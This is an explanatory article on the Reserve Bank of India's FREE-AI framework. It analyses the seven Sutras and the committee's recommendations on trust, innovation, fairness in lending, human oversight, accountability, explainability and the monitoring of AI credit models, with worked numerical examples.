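# The Seven Sutras of the Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI Framework

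## Who wrote the seven Sutras, and why trust comes first

The seven Sutras are principles for using artificial intelligence (AI) in Indian finance. An eight-person committee wrote them for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, which published them on 13 August 2025 as part of a longer report. The firms the RBI supervises, which it calls regulated entities, include commercial and co-operative banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies. The committee meant the Sutras for these firms, for anyone else who builds AI for Indian finance, and for the regulators.

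### The committee and its task

The RBI announced its plan for the committee on 6 December 2024, alongside a monetary policy decision. Shaktikanta Das, then the governor, named algorithmic bias, the explainability of decisions and data privacy among the risks of AI, according to Informist's *To set up committee to form framework for ethical use of AI* (2024), a news report from the same day. The bank formed the committee on 26 December. Its press release that day, *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024), gave the members six months from their first meeting to study how far financial firms had adopted AI, review what regulators elsewhere were doing, identify risks, and recommend a framework for responsible use.

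Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, chaired the committee. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI school at IIT Madras, was the other academic. Abhishek Singh came from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Debjani Ghosh came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and had earlier been president of the technology industry association NASSCOM. Rahul Matthan is a partner at the law firm Trilegal. Anjani Rathor was in charge of digital experience at HDFC Bank, and Sree Hari Nagaralu led security AI research at Microsoft India. Suvendu Pati, from the RBI's own fintech department, was member secretary.

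The annexes to the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) list more than 70 organisations and individuals whom the committee or its secretariat met. Most are banks, lenders, payment firms, consultancies and technology companies. None is a consumer organisation, and nobody on the list represented borrowers or depositors.

AI was still uncommon in the sector. The RBI surveyed 612 supervised entities between February and May 2025 and found that 127 of them, about one in five, were using or developing an AI system. Some used it for credit underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. Bias means that a model treats some people or groups systematically differently from others, for instance because its training data represented them badly. The "black box" problem is that people often cannot tell how a model reached its result, which makes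 a wrong refusal hard to explain or audit.

### Seven Sutras, six pillars, 26 recommendations

*Sutra* is Sanskrit for "thread", and the committee wanted firms to weave the principles through every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement. The word also traditionally means a short aphorism, which suits principles that are each explained in one line.

| Sutra | Subject | The committee's gloss |
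|---|---|---|
| Sutra 1: Trust is the Foundation | Public confidence in finance | "Trust is non-negotiable and should remain uncompromised" |
| Sutra 2: People First | Human authority over AI | "AI should augment human decision-making but defer to human judgment and citizen interest" |
| Sutra 3: Innovation over Restraint | The default attitude to new uses | "Foster responsible innovation with purpose" |
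| Sutra 4: Fairness and Equity | Bias and exclusion | "AI outcomes should be fair and non-discriminatory" |
| Sutra 5: Accountability | Who answers for errors | "Accountability rests with the entities deploying AI" |
| Sutra 6: Understandable by Design | Explanation and disclosure | "Ensure explainability for trust" |
| Sutra 7: Safety, Resilience, and Sustainability | Security, continuity and energy use | "AI systems should be secure, resilient and energy efficient" |

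To put the Sutras into practice, the committee made 26 recommendations under six pillars. Half are meant to encourage innovation. They fall under Infrastructure (1 to 5), which covers shared data and computing power, Policy (6 to 9), and Capacity (10 to 13), which is mostly training. The other half deal with risk and fall under Governance (14 to 17), Protection (18 to 22) and Assurance (23 to 26). For each recommendation, the committee said who should act and roughly when. Recommendation 14, for example, is that every firm should have an AI policy approved by its board. It is addressed to regulated entities and industry bodies, for the medium term.

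The committee sorted the recommendations by pillar, not by Sutra, so readers have to work out which practical steps match each principle. Under Sutra 2, for example, citizens should know when they are dealing with AI. In its discussion of Recommendation 18, on consumer protection, the committee wanted firms to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them switch to a human.

### Legal status

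The committee had a mandate to recommend, so the Sutras are not regulation. In the accompanying press release, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical* (2025), the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) wrote only that it was placing the committee's report on its website. It did not adopt the Sutras as rules or set a date for compliance. A bank that ignored a Sutra in August 2025 therefore broke no rule unless an existing one covered the same ground, as some did. For example, the RBI's digital lending guidelines already required lenders to assess creditworthiness in a way that an auditor can check.

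The committee wanted the Sutras to carry more weight over time. In the discussion before Recommendation 6, it urged regulators to base a sector-wide AI policy on the Sutras and to treat them as "the minimum baseline standards for AI adoption". The wording of the recommendation itself is a little softer. The policy should be "anchored in" the Sutras, and the phrase about a minimum baseline is missing.

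The Sutras can also influence firms through audits and board policies. In paragraph 4.4.73, the committee wrote that an auditor should verify that an AI system works technically and "aligns with the 7 Sutras". The committee's outline for a firm's AI policy also has a section for principles in line with the Sutras, and the board may take its organisation's needs into account when writing it.

The RBI has moved slowly on the first route so far. When it issued guidance on model risk on 3 December 2026, it referred to the committee's report and said that further AI-specific requirements may follow, but gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

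### Sutra 1: Trust is the Foundation

In explaining Sutra 1, the committee said that financial firms cannot compromise on trust because they look after people's money. Their AI systems should strengthen public trust in the financial system. Firms should build trust into a system deliberately and not treat it as "a by-product of compliance". The explanation ends with the aim to "build trust in AI systems and build trust through AI systems".

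Trust in AI systems is confidence in the tool, as when a loan officer relies on a credit score or a customer believes a chatbot's answer about a fee. Trust through AI systems is confidence in finance that grows because the tool works well. One of the committee's examples is fraud detection that protects vulnerable users in real time and so builds trust in digital payments. Customers can gain this trust without knowing that AI is involved. They may also lose confidence in the bank if a fraud filter keeps blocking legitimate payments, whatever they think of AI.

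The committee gives its reasons for putting trust first in paragraphs 4.1.1 to 4.1.5 of the Reserve Bank of India report. It argues that because people's money and livelihoods are at stake, a loss of trust can lead to systemic shocks, fraud and litigation as well as a damaged reputation, and that trust is hard to win back. Both points are sound, and neither is specific to AI. In a bank run, for example, depositors who lose confidence in a bank can bring it down even if its loans are good. Since fixing a product after launch may not restore lost trust, a firm has reason to take care before launching it.

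The committee's other reason is weaker. It argued that people will not adopt even a powerful technology unless they trust it, so trust speeds up the use of AI and is not just a regulatory burden. Some of the RBI's own survey work supports this. In follow-up talks with technology heads at 55 firms, RBI staff found reluctance to put generative AI in front of customers because of sensitive data, bias and a lack of explainability. But the same research attributed the gap between large and small institutions mainly to limited capacity, a weak business case and cost. The evidence about the public is even thinner. The committee wrote that many people find AI opaque and worry about decisions nobody can explain, but it cited no survey of the public, and its own surveys went to firms.

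Another problem is that the people with the most to lose often have no say in whether a firm adopts AI. A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, for example, can keep using it even if applicants don't trust it, at least until they have somewhere better to borrow. Commercial self-interest may therefore push a firm to win the trust of its staff and its most valuable customers, but not of the people the committee most wanted to protect.

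### Trust and trustworthiness

People can also trust what does not deserve it. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separated the question of whom people trust from the question of who is trustworthy. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust, but trustworthiness is much harder to judge because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill gave the example of supposedly canny finance professionals who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. People also make the opposite mistake, as when parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and risked measles for their children. In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill concluded that people should aim to place and refuse trust well, because simply aiming for more trust is not intelligent. That means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in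 the matter at hand.

This distinction exposes a gap in the wording of Sutra 1. Suppose a lender's model has been turning down good applicants from one district. Public trust stays intact as long as nobody finds out, but falls when the lender discovers the fault and reports it. On a literal reading, the lender would comply with Sutra 1 only by keeping quiet.

The committee plainly did not intend that. Elsewhere it asked firms to report AI incidents promptly and to publish information about their use of AI. It also wrote that trust "cannot be assumed" and that firms have to build and sustain it, earning it by putting people first. The sensible reading is that firms should deserve trust and let the public's attitude follow. But a compliance officer who had only the text of Sutra 1 would have to supply that reading.

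In a philosophical paper, Wright argued that trustworthiness is more than reliability. A trustworthy person has the opportunity to let us down, and takes into account the value of the trust we have placed in them. This is not true of an ordinary credit-scoring model. If Wright is correct, people can rely on the model, but they trust or mistrust the bank, and "trust in AI systems" is shorthand for trust in the people who chose, tested and supervise them. That fits Sutra 5, under which a firm cannot hand its accountability to an algorithm.

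Under the committee's approach, a firm would show that it deserves trust largely through audit and disclosure. O'Neill warned in her lecture that audit is worth having if it gives people evidence on which to grant or refuse trust, but that much of what passes for accountability is too complex for the people who need it. For example, patients sign consent forms they cannot follow, which protects the doctor from liability but does little for trust. O'Neill also pointed out that public trust had fallen in the polls during two or three decades of stricter accountability.

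Most of the committee's measures would produce evidence for experts. Supervisors and auditors would see a firm's inventory of AI systems, and auditors would also examine its data, models and outputs. For everyone else, the committee proposed that firms disclose information about governance, areas of use, consumer protection and complaints in annual reports and on websites. A borrower might learn something from the complaint figures, but a description of the firm's governance framework would be little help in judging whether a particular loan refusal was sound.

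### What Sutra 1 adds to the other six

If a bank already satisfies the other Sutras, it is hard to name anything more it must do to satisfy Sutra 1. Its staff can already override the AI, its models do not discriminate, the bank understands the results and answers for them, and its systems are secure. None of the checks on the committee's audit list measures trust either. Auditors would certify that the data is accurate and unbiased, that the model suits its purpose and resists manipulation, and that its decisions are explainable, fair and consistent.

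Data privacy comes closest to being an exception. The committee mentioned unethical data sourcing when it argued for trust, and none of the other six Sutras deals with personal data. But the text of Sutra 1 does not mention personal data either, and the practical duties are in Recommendation 15, on data governance.

The committee best explains why trust comes first in paragraphs 4.1.1 to 4.1.5, which treat trust as the purpose of the whole framework. It said that AI carries significant risks which only an appropriate framework can reduce, in reply to advocates of minimal regulation who argue that a lighter regime fosters innovation. It wanted policymakers to strike a balance in which innovation reinforces trust in the financial system and safeguards preserve it. The other Sutras then serve that purpose, and knowing the purpose helps when they don't cover a case. In a lecture text on a University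 of Cambridge page, O'Neill argued that we need trust "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete". A bank that has passed every check may still find a harm that no check anticipated, and Sutra 1, if it is about deserving trust, gives the bank a reason to address it.

The passage also concerns trust in the financial system, so a bank should count the damage that its own failure would do to confidence in other banks. Regulators have a duty too, since the committee wrote that regulated entities must be able to trust in the "clarity, consistency, and certainty of policies". Firms seem to want this, as 85% of respondents to the RBI's more detailed survey saw a need for a regulatory framework. None of the other six Sutras covers predictable rules, and principles without legal force only partly provide them.

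The word "non-negotiable" could be read as ranking trust above the other Sutras, though the committee never ranked them and described them as an interconnected whole. If trust does come first, it limits Sutra 3, which puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all other things are equal. Innovation would not take priority where a new product puts public trust at risk.

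## Innovation over restraint, and fairness and equity

Sutras 3 and 4 both reflect the hope that AI will bring more people into formal finance. Banks usually judge loan applicants by their collateral, financial statements and past loans, and a farm worker or street vendor may have none of these. In paragraph 2.1.3 of the Reserve Bank of India report, the committee suggested that AI could assess such people from other records, such as utility payments, mobile phone use, tax filings and online sales. It also hoped that voice services in regional languages would open up banking to people who cannot read well. Innovation and fairness support each other where this works, but they can conflict if a lender uses a new model to reach excluded people and treats them badly.

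### Sutra 3: Innovation over Restraint

In its explanation of Sutra 3, the committee put responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint" on one condition, "all other things being equal". This is much narrower than the general order of priority that the title suggests. Read literally, it is a tie-breaker that applies when launching a product and holding it back look equally good in every other respect, which is rare.

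The word "responsible" narrows the principle further. The committee used it for innovation that fits society's values and aims to maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm. A product that fits this description already meets most of the requirements a cautious person would set. But because "overall benefit" is a total, large gains for many customers could outweigh serious harm to a few, who would have to rely on Sutra 4 for protection.

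Sutra 3 is more useful as a rule about who has the burden of proof. Suppose a bank has built a loan assistant that speaks Marathi and must decide whether to launch it now or test it for another six months. If early tests show that the assistant misquotes interest rates, other things are not equal, and Sutra 3 gives the bank no reason to launch. If the tests have found no problems, and the only reason to wait is that something unforeseen might go wrong, Sutra 3 favours launching. On this reading, anyone who wants to hold a product back has to name a specific risk, whereas a precautionary rule would require the bank to show that the product is safe.

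The committee did not spell this out, and a manager who quotes only the title could use it to overrule a specific objection. The title also fits badly with paragraph 4.4.2, where the committee wrote that encouraging innovation and reducing risk "are not competing objectives", since objectives that never compete don't need to be ranked. The title probably reflects the feedback the committee received. In paragraph 1.5.2, it said that its consultations and the survey feedback had persuaded it to put specific emphasis on innovation, and most of the people it had heard from worked for firms.

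### The risk of not adopting AI

The committee's main argument for Sutra 3 is that banks also take a risk by not using AI. It wrote in paragraph 2.2.16 that AI is often the only effective defence against criminals who use AI, and that rural areas could fall further behind if lenders do not adopt tools such as alternative credit scoring.

The point about crime is strong, because the threat grows whether or not a bank responds. The point about rural areas depends on lenders using AI to reach new borrowers. Deputy Governor Shirish Chandra Murmu (2026), in *A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking*, noted that first-time borrowers' share of new commercial credit had fallen from 52% in 2022-23 to 42% in 2025-26, although lenders had better data and analytical tools than ever. These figures cast doubt on the idea that better technology widens access by itself, though they do not isolate the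 effect of AI, and the number of first-time borrowers may have risen even as their share fell. RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra (2026), in *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance*, a September speech to a fintech conference, offered a commercial explanation: the industry drifts towards people who already have bank accounts and credit records because serving them is more profitable.

Murmu also described a success that began more than three decades ago, when the development bank NABARD linked about 500 self-help groups to the banking system. Their members had little collateral and no credit history, but they repaid reliably, and the programme now covers almost 100 million households. The information lenders needed already existed in the members' saving habits and their knowledge of one another. This supports the committee's hope that lenders can learn to judge people without credit records, though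 the programme began long before lenders had today's AI.

The committee also thought that India might choose differently from richer countries. It wrote in paragraph 3.1.3 that Western frameworks concentrate on reducing risk and that the Global South may take another approach. In paragraph 3.3.16, it added that India can adopt the safeguards common elsewhere, provided it does not deny itself the use of AI for development. It did not argue the point at length, but a few months' delay matters more in a country where many people cannot borrow than in one where most already can, because it keeps people waiting for something they need. But poverty is also a reason for care, since an unaffordable loan does more harm to a family without savings.

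In *Winning in the AI Era*, a speech at the FIBAC banking conference on 11 August 2026, RBI governor Malhotra (2026) took up the committee's argument, telling bankers that the RBI sees AI as a capability to harness responsibly and "not merely as a risk to be contained". He gave five reasons for banks to act: cheaper credit for people without financial records, better customer service, voice banking in Indian languages, lower operating costs, and fraud detection that can keep up with AI-driven fraud.

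The speech was more balanced than the title of Sutra 3. Malhotra also listed seven risks and said that the banks that adopt the most AI, or adopt it fastest, will not necessarily win. He said every institution, large or small, should treat some safeguards as immediate priorities, including stress tests before deployment and the ability to explain lending decisions.

### The case for caution

Others at the RBI have put more weight on restraint. In September 2025, Deputy Governor M Rajeshwar Rao said that excitement about AI's benefits should not overshadow prudent risk management, as Panda reported in Business Standard. Rao was asking for measured adoption and did not reject Sutra 3.

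The committee itself made points that better support a precautionary argument. It acknowledged in paragraph 4.4.59 that harm from AI sometimes becomes visible only after it has affected several people, and in paragraph 2.2.4 that automation can multiply a fault across a huge number of transactions. A faulty model can turn down loan applicants across the country before anyone notices, whereas a prejudiced loan officer affects one branch. If people must name a specific risk before they hold a product back, they will miss the faults that nobody has thought of yet.

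A defender of Sutra 3 can answer that caution also harms people, but that this harm is harder to see because someone who never received an offer has nothing to complain about, whereas a customer whom a bank mistreats may complain. A small trial would partly address both concerns, because it can reveal faults while few people are exposed. The RBI's approach, as Governor Malhotra described it in September, is similar. It regulates lightly while an innovation is new and the risk contained, and steps in when the activity grows large enough to threaten the system or when firms' conduct towards consumers calls for it. He also warned fintech firms against scaling first and seeking forgiveness later, though Sutra 3 itself does not mention scale.

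The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (June 2026) is more cautious. Under paragraph 50, a firm should use AI only where it can effectively manage the risk, which puts the burden of proof back on the firm. Paragraph 25 is stricter, stating that a firm should not use any model that harms consumers. Taken literally, this could rule out almost every credit model, since they all turn away some people who would have repaid.

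### Graded liability

Recommendation 8 applies the principle of Sutra 3 to mistakes. The committee argued that because AI systems are probabilistic, even a careful firm will make some errors, and that punishing every error would lead developers to constrain useful systems too tightly. It therefore proposed graded liability, which separates a firm's liability to its customers from how supervisors treat the firm.

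Suppose a lender's model misreads the incomes of delivery workers, and the lender charges 2,000 of them too much interest. The lender must compensate all of them, however careful it was. The supervisor then checks whether the lender had the prescribed safeguards, such as incident reporting, independent audits and regular red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). If it did, and this is its first failure, the supervisor gives it a reasonable opportunity to find and fix the cause rather than automatically taking full-scale action. A lender that does so gets credit for it. If the fault keeps returning because the lender never dealt with it, the supervisor can take full action, including penalties that match the seriousness of the case. A grossly negligent lender gets no leniency, even for a first failure.

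This gives firms a good reason to look for faults and report them. But the committee did not define a repeated failure. If the model underestimates delivery workers' incomes in March and farmers' incomes in September, the lender could call each a first failure. It is also harder to compensate an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused than a borrower it overcharged by a definite sum, because the lost opportunity is hard to value and the applicant may never find out that the model was wrong.

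The appeal to probability is also weak for much of the sector. The committee noted in paragraph 3.3.4 of the Reserve Bank of India report that most surveyed firms relied on simple rule-based systems and moderately complex machine learning. A rule-based system always gives the same answer for the same data, so the firm can usually trace an error to a rule that somebody wrote.

### Sutra 4: Fairness and Equity

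Under Sutra 4, firms should design and test AI systems so that outcomes are unbiased and do not discriminate against individuals or groups, and they should use AI to widen access to financial services. A bank can meet either duty without meeting the other. It could treat all its applicants alike but lend only to salaried people in large cities, which brings nobody new into the financial system, or it could sign up a million first-time borrowers but charge women more than men with the same finances. The committee also included a weaker standard, that AI should not "accentuate exclusion and inequity", which a firm could meet by leaving existing inequality unchanged.

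C S Setty, chairman of State Bank of India, warned that biased AI systems could exclude rural, small and new-to-credit borrowers, according to Rediff's *SBI Chairman Urges Financial Inclusion In AI Lending Systems* (2026). Malhotra explained in August that a model trained on past lending decisions may learn old biases against certain places, occupations and communities.

However, the committee did not name a measure of fairness. Its glossary defines fairness as freedom from "undesirable bias or discrimination", without specifying which bias is undesirable. It defines equity as "fair treatment of individuals". Under paragraph 54(3) of the Reserve Bank of India's draft model risk guidance, firms should assess fairness where a model might treat some customer groups unfairly, and recalibrate or redesign the model if necessary, but each firm has to choose its own test.

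### One model, two results

The choice of test matters. In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from urban areas and 1,000 from rural areas. Among these applicants, 800 urban and 500 rural applicants would repay a loan. The lender's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and nobody else.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
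| Approved | 720 | 450 |
| Would repay but refused | 80 | 50 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 72% | 45% |

Sutra 4 can be read in two ways, since the committee asked for unbiased "outcomes" and ruled out discrimination against both individuals and groups. It could mean that a lender should treat good borrowers alike wherever they live, a standard computer scientists call equal opportunity. The model meets this standard because good borrowers have a 90% chance of approval in both places. Sutra 4 could also mean that each group should have the same outcomes, which is called demographic parity. The model fails that test, with approval rates of 72% and 45%.

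Even a perfect model would leave a gap, approving 80% of urban applicants and 50% of rural applicants. To approve 72% of rural applicants, the lender would have to make 720 loans, at least 220 of them to people who would not repay. Those people would end up with debts and damaged credit records, which would do little for inclusion. The lender could instead cut urban approvals to 450, but it would then refuse another 270 people who would have repaid, without helping any rural applicants. Equal opportunity is therefore the better reading of the duty not to discriminate.

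Whether the model meets the duty to widen access depends on how many rural applicants the lender approved before using it. If staff used to approve 200 of every 1,000, the model has brought in 250 more. If they used to approve 500, the model has increased exclusion, even though it treats good borrowers alike. The lender should also ask why only half of the rural applicants would repay. If monthly instalments do not suit people who earn most of their money at harvest time, a different repayment schedule might help more than any change to the model.

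Real lenders face a harder problem because they learn whether people repay only by lending to them. The lender in the example would never learn that the 50 good rural borrowers it turned away would have repaid. Murmu warned lenders not to treat missing information as bad information, and pointed out that a model that performs well overall can still fail a small, vulnerable group. Suppose the lender had 1,900 urban applicants and 100 rural ones, with the same repayment rates as before. If its model approved 90% of the good urban borrowers but only half of the good rural ones, it would still approve 89% of good borrowers overall. The lender would see the fault only if it tested each group separately, and only about a third of the AI-using firms in the RBI's survey checked for bias.

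Removing sensitive information from the model does not solve this. In paragraph 4.4.51, the committee wanted firms to check that sensitive attributes are excluded before they approve a product. But a model can infer much the same information from a postcode or an occupation. To find out whether it has, a lender needs to know which groups its applicants belong to, even if the model never uses that information.

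### Lighter checks for small loans

Sutras 3 and 4 conflict in Recommendation 7. To encourage AI that widens access, regulators would lower compliance expectations "as far as is possible, without compromising basic safeguards". The committee's main example is loans under ₹1 lakh (₹100,000). It argued that existing expectations, particularly on model validation (checking that a model works as intended), can deter lenders from using AI to offer them.

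The cost of validating models could limit inclusion, because small lenders spread it over fewer loans. Suppose that validating a model costs ₹20 lakh and the average loan is ₹50,000. A lender that makes 10,000 loans spends ₹200 per loan on validation, but one that makes 1,000 spends ₹2,000, or 4% of the loan. Some small lenders would give up, and their customers might have to go to a moneylender. But when firms discussed inclusion with RBI staff, the obstacles they raised were sparse data, gaps in financial literacy, cost and returns. Validation may be part of the cost, but the committee offered no evidence that it is a large part.

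The committee's precedent, the RBI's simplified identity checks for basic savings accounts, is also a poor match. Identity checks exist mainly to keep criminals out of the financial system, so an honest customer loses little when a bank relaxes them. But validating a lending model protects the borrower as well as the bank.

The committee was also inconsistent about how risky such lending is. It reserved the more tolerant approach for "low-risk AI solutions" in the executive summary, but in paragraph 4.4.44 it listed credit underwriting as a high-risk use, with no exception for small loans, and in paragraph 4.4.74 it asked for detailed audits of credit decisions. A ₹50,000 loan is a small risk for a bank, but it may be the largest sum the borrower has ever owed. Many of these borrowers are the people Sutra 4 is most meant to protect. Lenders have little past data on them, so the lenders' models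 are more likely to be wrong.

To address this danger, the committee set out three "planks" in paragraph 4.4.27. First, compliance should be proportionate, so that firms are willing to use AI for inclusion. Second, models should have built-in protections so that newly included people are treated fairly, and decisions should be explainable enough to ensure there is no direct or indirect discrimination. Third, there should be clear guardrails against predatory lending, hidden charges and similar abuses.

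These are the right aims, but they do not resolve the conflict, because validation is one of the main ways a lender finds out whether it has met them. Explaining individual decisions is not enough. A lender may tell an applicant that irregular phone top-ups lowered her score, but it would have to compare approval rates to find that the model has shut out most seasonal workers. The committee did not list the "basic safeguards" that must stay. Regulators could reasonably cut paperwork and layers of approval for small loans, but they should keep separate tests for each customer group and a human review of disputed refusals.

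Recommendation 8 could make the problem worse. It offers leniency to firms that followed the prescribed safeguards, so if regulators prescribe fewer safeguards for small loans, a lender could check its model less and still qualify for leniency when the model fails. The committee also proposed better ways to promote inclusion. In paragraph 4.4.16, it suggested incentives for firms that use AI to reach new-to-credit customers, and under Recommendation 26 an industry body would maintain shared tools for testing fairness. Both would make inclusion cheaper for lenders without weakening the checks on their models.

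Under paragraph 29 of the Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 draft, every model should go through independent validation, including models used for small loans. How thorough the validation is depends on the model's risk tier. The tier takes account of effects on consumers, and under paragraph 20 one factor should not offset another, so a bank could not call a model low-risk just because the loans are small next to its balance sheet. According to EconoTimes, effects on consumers still count towards a model's tier in the final guidance of 3 December.

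## Human control, accountability, understandability and safety

Sutras 2, 5, 6 and 7 cover who controls an AI system, who answers for it, who understands it and how well it withstands failure. A hypothetical loan application helps to compare them. A tailor asks her bank for ₹3 lakh to buy sewing machines, and the bank assesses her with a credit model licensed from a software vendor. The model gives her a score of 540, below the bank's cut-off of 600, so the bank refuses the loan. Her score is low because the vendor's data shows her sales stopping in March, when in fact she switched to a payment app that the vendor has no data from.

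### Sutra 2: People First

Under Sutra 2, people should keep "final authority" over AI and be able to overrule it, especially when human safety or the good of society is at stake. They should also know when content comes from AI and when they are interacting with an AI system. The committee's stated reason was that people come to trust AI when human safety and interests are at its core. The tailor's case suggests a more practical reason. A person can find out things that are missing from the model's data, as a loan officer could by phoning her to ask what happened in March.

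For that to work, the officer needs the power to reverse the refusal, access to the data behind the score, and enough time. In paragraph 4.4.49 of the Reserve Bank of India report, the committee accepted that AI might handle routine or low-risk tasks alone, but it called human oversight critical for the rest and classed credit underwriting as high-risk. It did not say whether a person must approve each decision or may watch the system and step in. Approving each decision costs much more. If a bank decides 50,000 applications a month and an officer spends ten minutes on each, the work takes more than 8,300 hours, or about 50 full-time staff. A bank that employs fewer people will push them to go faster. An officer who clears a case every minute has the formal authority to reverse a refusal but too little time to use it properly, and hurried staff are prone to automation bias, the tendency to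 accept a machine's result without questioning it.

The bank could save money by reviewing only the refusals that applicants dispute, but the tailor may not know she has anything to dispute. She filled in an ordinary loan form and never used a chatbot, so a duty to tell people when they are "interacting with AI systems" may not cover her. The committee partly addressed this gap in Annexure IV by suggesting that the RBI's digital lending guidelines could require lenders to disclose their use of AI in credit assessments.

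Under Sutra 2, AI should also defer to "human judgment and citizen interest", but the two can conflict. If the model had approved the tailor and an officer had overruled it out of prejudice against her neighbourhood, deferring to human judgment would have harmed her interest. A bank can guard against this by recording every override and checking whether officers overrule the model more often for some groups than for others.

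### Sutra 5: Accountability

Sutra 5 makes firms that deploy AI "fully accountable" for its decisions and outcomes, however autonomous the system is. They should assign accountability clearly and cannot delegate it to the model or its algorithm, a point Governor Malhotra repeated to bankers in August 2026.

The committee explained in paragraph 2.2.6 that when a model gives biased results because its training data was unrepresentative, the fault could lie with the firm using it, the developer or the supplier of the data. The tailor's bank could blame the vendor, and the vendor could blame whoever sold it the payment records. The tailor has no contract with either of them. Under Sutra 5, she only has to deal with the bank, which is the right party because it chose the model and can stop using it. The bank can try to recover the cost of putting things right from the vendor under their contract.

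In paragraph 3.2.3.1, the committee said that a bank is not outsourcing when it uses a vendor's AI model within its own operations, so its internal risk policies apply as usual. It is outsourcing if it hires another company that uses AI to assess applicants. The bank is still liable in that case, but the committee found that outsourcing agreements did not explicitly cover AI-specific risks. It suggested clauses requiring vendors and their subcontractors to disclose their use of AI.

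A bank can be accountable for a model that it cannot inspect. If a vendor refuses to reveal its data sources, for example, the bank would have to answer for an error it had no way of finding. Sutra 5 also leaves open who inside the bank should be accountable, and if the duty falls on the whole bank, there is a risk that no one will carry it out.

A third gap appears if the tailor applies to five banks that all license the same model, because one mistake in the model can lead all five to refuse her. Each bank answers only for its own decision, so no bank is accountable for shutting her out of the market. Under Recommendation 23, regulators would keep a sector-wide record of AI models. The record would not get her a loan, but it would help regulators spot the danger because they could see that many lenders depend on one vendor.

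### Sutra 6: Understandable by Design

According to Sutra 6, developers should make an AI system understandable from the start and not treat this as "an afterthought". The system must come with disclosures, and the firm that deploys it should understand its outcomes. The committee tied understandability to trust, but it also makes Sutras 2 and 5 workable. Unless they know why a score is low, an officer cannot sensibly override it and the bank cannot correct the fault.

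Banks can use interpretation tools for this, such as SHAP and LIME, which the committee mentioned. SHAP assigns each piece of information a share of the result. Suppose the average applicant scores 640, 100 points more than the tailor. SHAP might attribute -130 points to her recorded sales, -20 to her short time in business and +50 to her record of repaying loans. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to hers. Either tool would point the officer to the sales figures but would not reveal that they were incomplete, because both tools explain only how the model used its data.

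The Sutra does not mention the customer. The bank would still comply if its staff understood the refusal but told the tailor nothing. The disclosure duty might help her, but the committee did not say who should receive disclosures or what they should contain. The OECD AI Principles, by contrast, also provide for people adversely affected by a system.

For customers, Recommendation 18 calls for "accessible recourse mechanisms", and in Annexure IV the committee suggested that the RBI's 2015 circular on customer service might include a process for contesting AI-driven decisions. The committee came closest to asking for an explanation in paragraph 3.2.3.4, where it described letting customers challenge AI decisions and seek clarification as desirable. The tailor needs to know the reason before she complains, because otherwise she can only say that she thinks the decision is wrong. If the bank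 tells her that her sales appear to have stopped in March, she can show it the records from her new app.

### Sutra 7: Safety, Resilience, and Sustainability

Under Sutra 7, AI systems should be secure, able to withstand physical, infrastructural and cyber risks, and able to detect anomalies and give early warning to limit harm. The sutra also includes a largely unrelated aim, that systems should "prioritise energy efficiency and frugality" so that the sector can keep adopting AI sustainably.

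In the tailor's case, security includes stopping fraudsters from feeding the model fake sales data. For high-risk uses such as lending, the committee wanted red teaming at least twice a year.

Early warning is harder. The tailor may be one of thousands of shopkeepers who moved to the new app that spring. The model was trained on data from a time when a halt in recorded sales usually meant a failing business, which is no longer true. Engineers call such a change drift. In paragraph 4.4.61, the committee explained that a model affected by drift may keep running without raising any alerts while its results get worse. The committee therefore wanted models that can signal that they are "unavailable" when they fail, so that backup processes take over, and it wanted firms to rehearse such failures. But a model can signal a failure only if someone has built a test that detects it, and the designers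 may not have anticipated a change in payment apps.

The committee's 26 recommendations include no measure on energy. The committee did not ask firms to record electricity use in their AI inventories, disclose it in annual reports or have auditors check it. The closest it came to practical advice was a remark in paragraph 2.1.6 that small language models can be resource-efficient. The model that scored the tailor probably uses little power, so the omission matters more for large language models that answer millions of customers. For those models, energy efficiency can also conflict with resilience, because backup systems and constant monitoring need extra computing power. The committee did not say which should take priority.

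### Checking 1% of decisions

One way the committee suggested to catch silent failures was for people to periodically check a sample of AI decisions, such as 1% (paragraph 4.4.62).

Suppose 100 of the bank's 50,000 decisions in a month are faulty, all of them refusals of shopkeepers who switched apps. The bank checks a random 1%, or 500 decisions. Each faulty decision has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. On average the reviewers will see one faulty refusal, which they could easily take for a one-off. If they recognise only half of the faults they see, the chance that they miss all 100 rises to about 61%.

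With perfect reviewers, the chance of finding no wrongful refusals falls to about 5% after three months, but by then the bank has wrongly refused 300 people. Checking 3% of decisions would reduce the chance to about the same level in one month, at three times the cost.

The 1% check is far better at catching widespread faults, and the committee proposed it alongside continuous monitoring. If 1,000 decisions a month were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 23,000. The check is weaker at catching faults that affect small groups, which a good overall average can also hide. A bank could protect these groups better by choosing its sample deliberately. If 2,000 applicants had sales that suddenly stopped, and the 100 shopkeepers were among them, a sample of 500 from those 2,000 would include about 25 of the faulty refusals, enough for reviewers to see a pattern.

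### What firms were doing in 2025

The RBI's survey of early 2025 found that most of the 127 firms using or developing AI lacked basic controls.

| Practice | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for bias | 35% | 44 |
| Had a human in the loop | 28% | 36 |
| Monitored drift | 21% | 27 |
| Kept audit logs | 18% | 23 |
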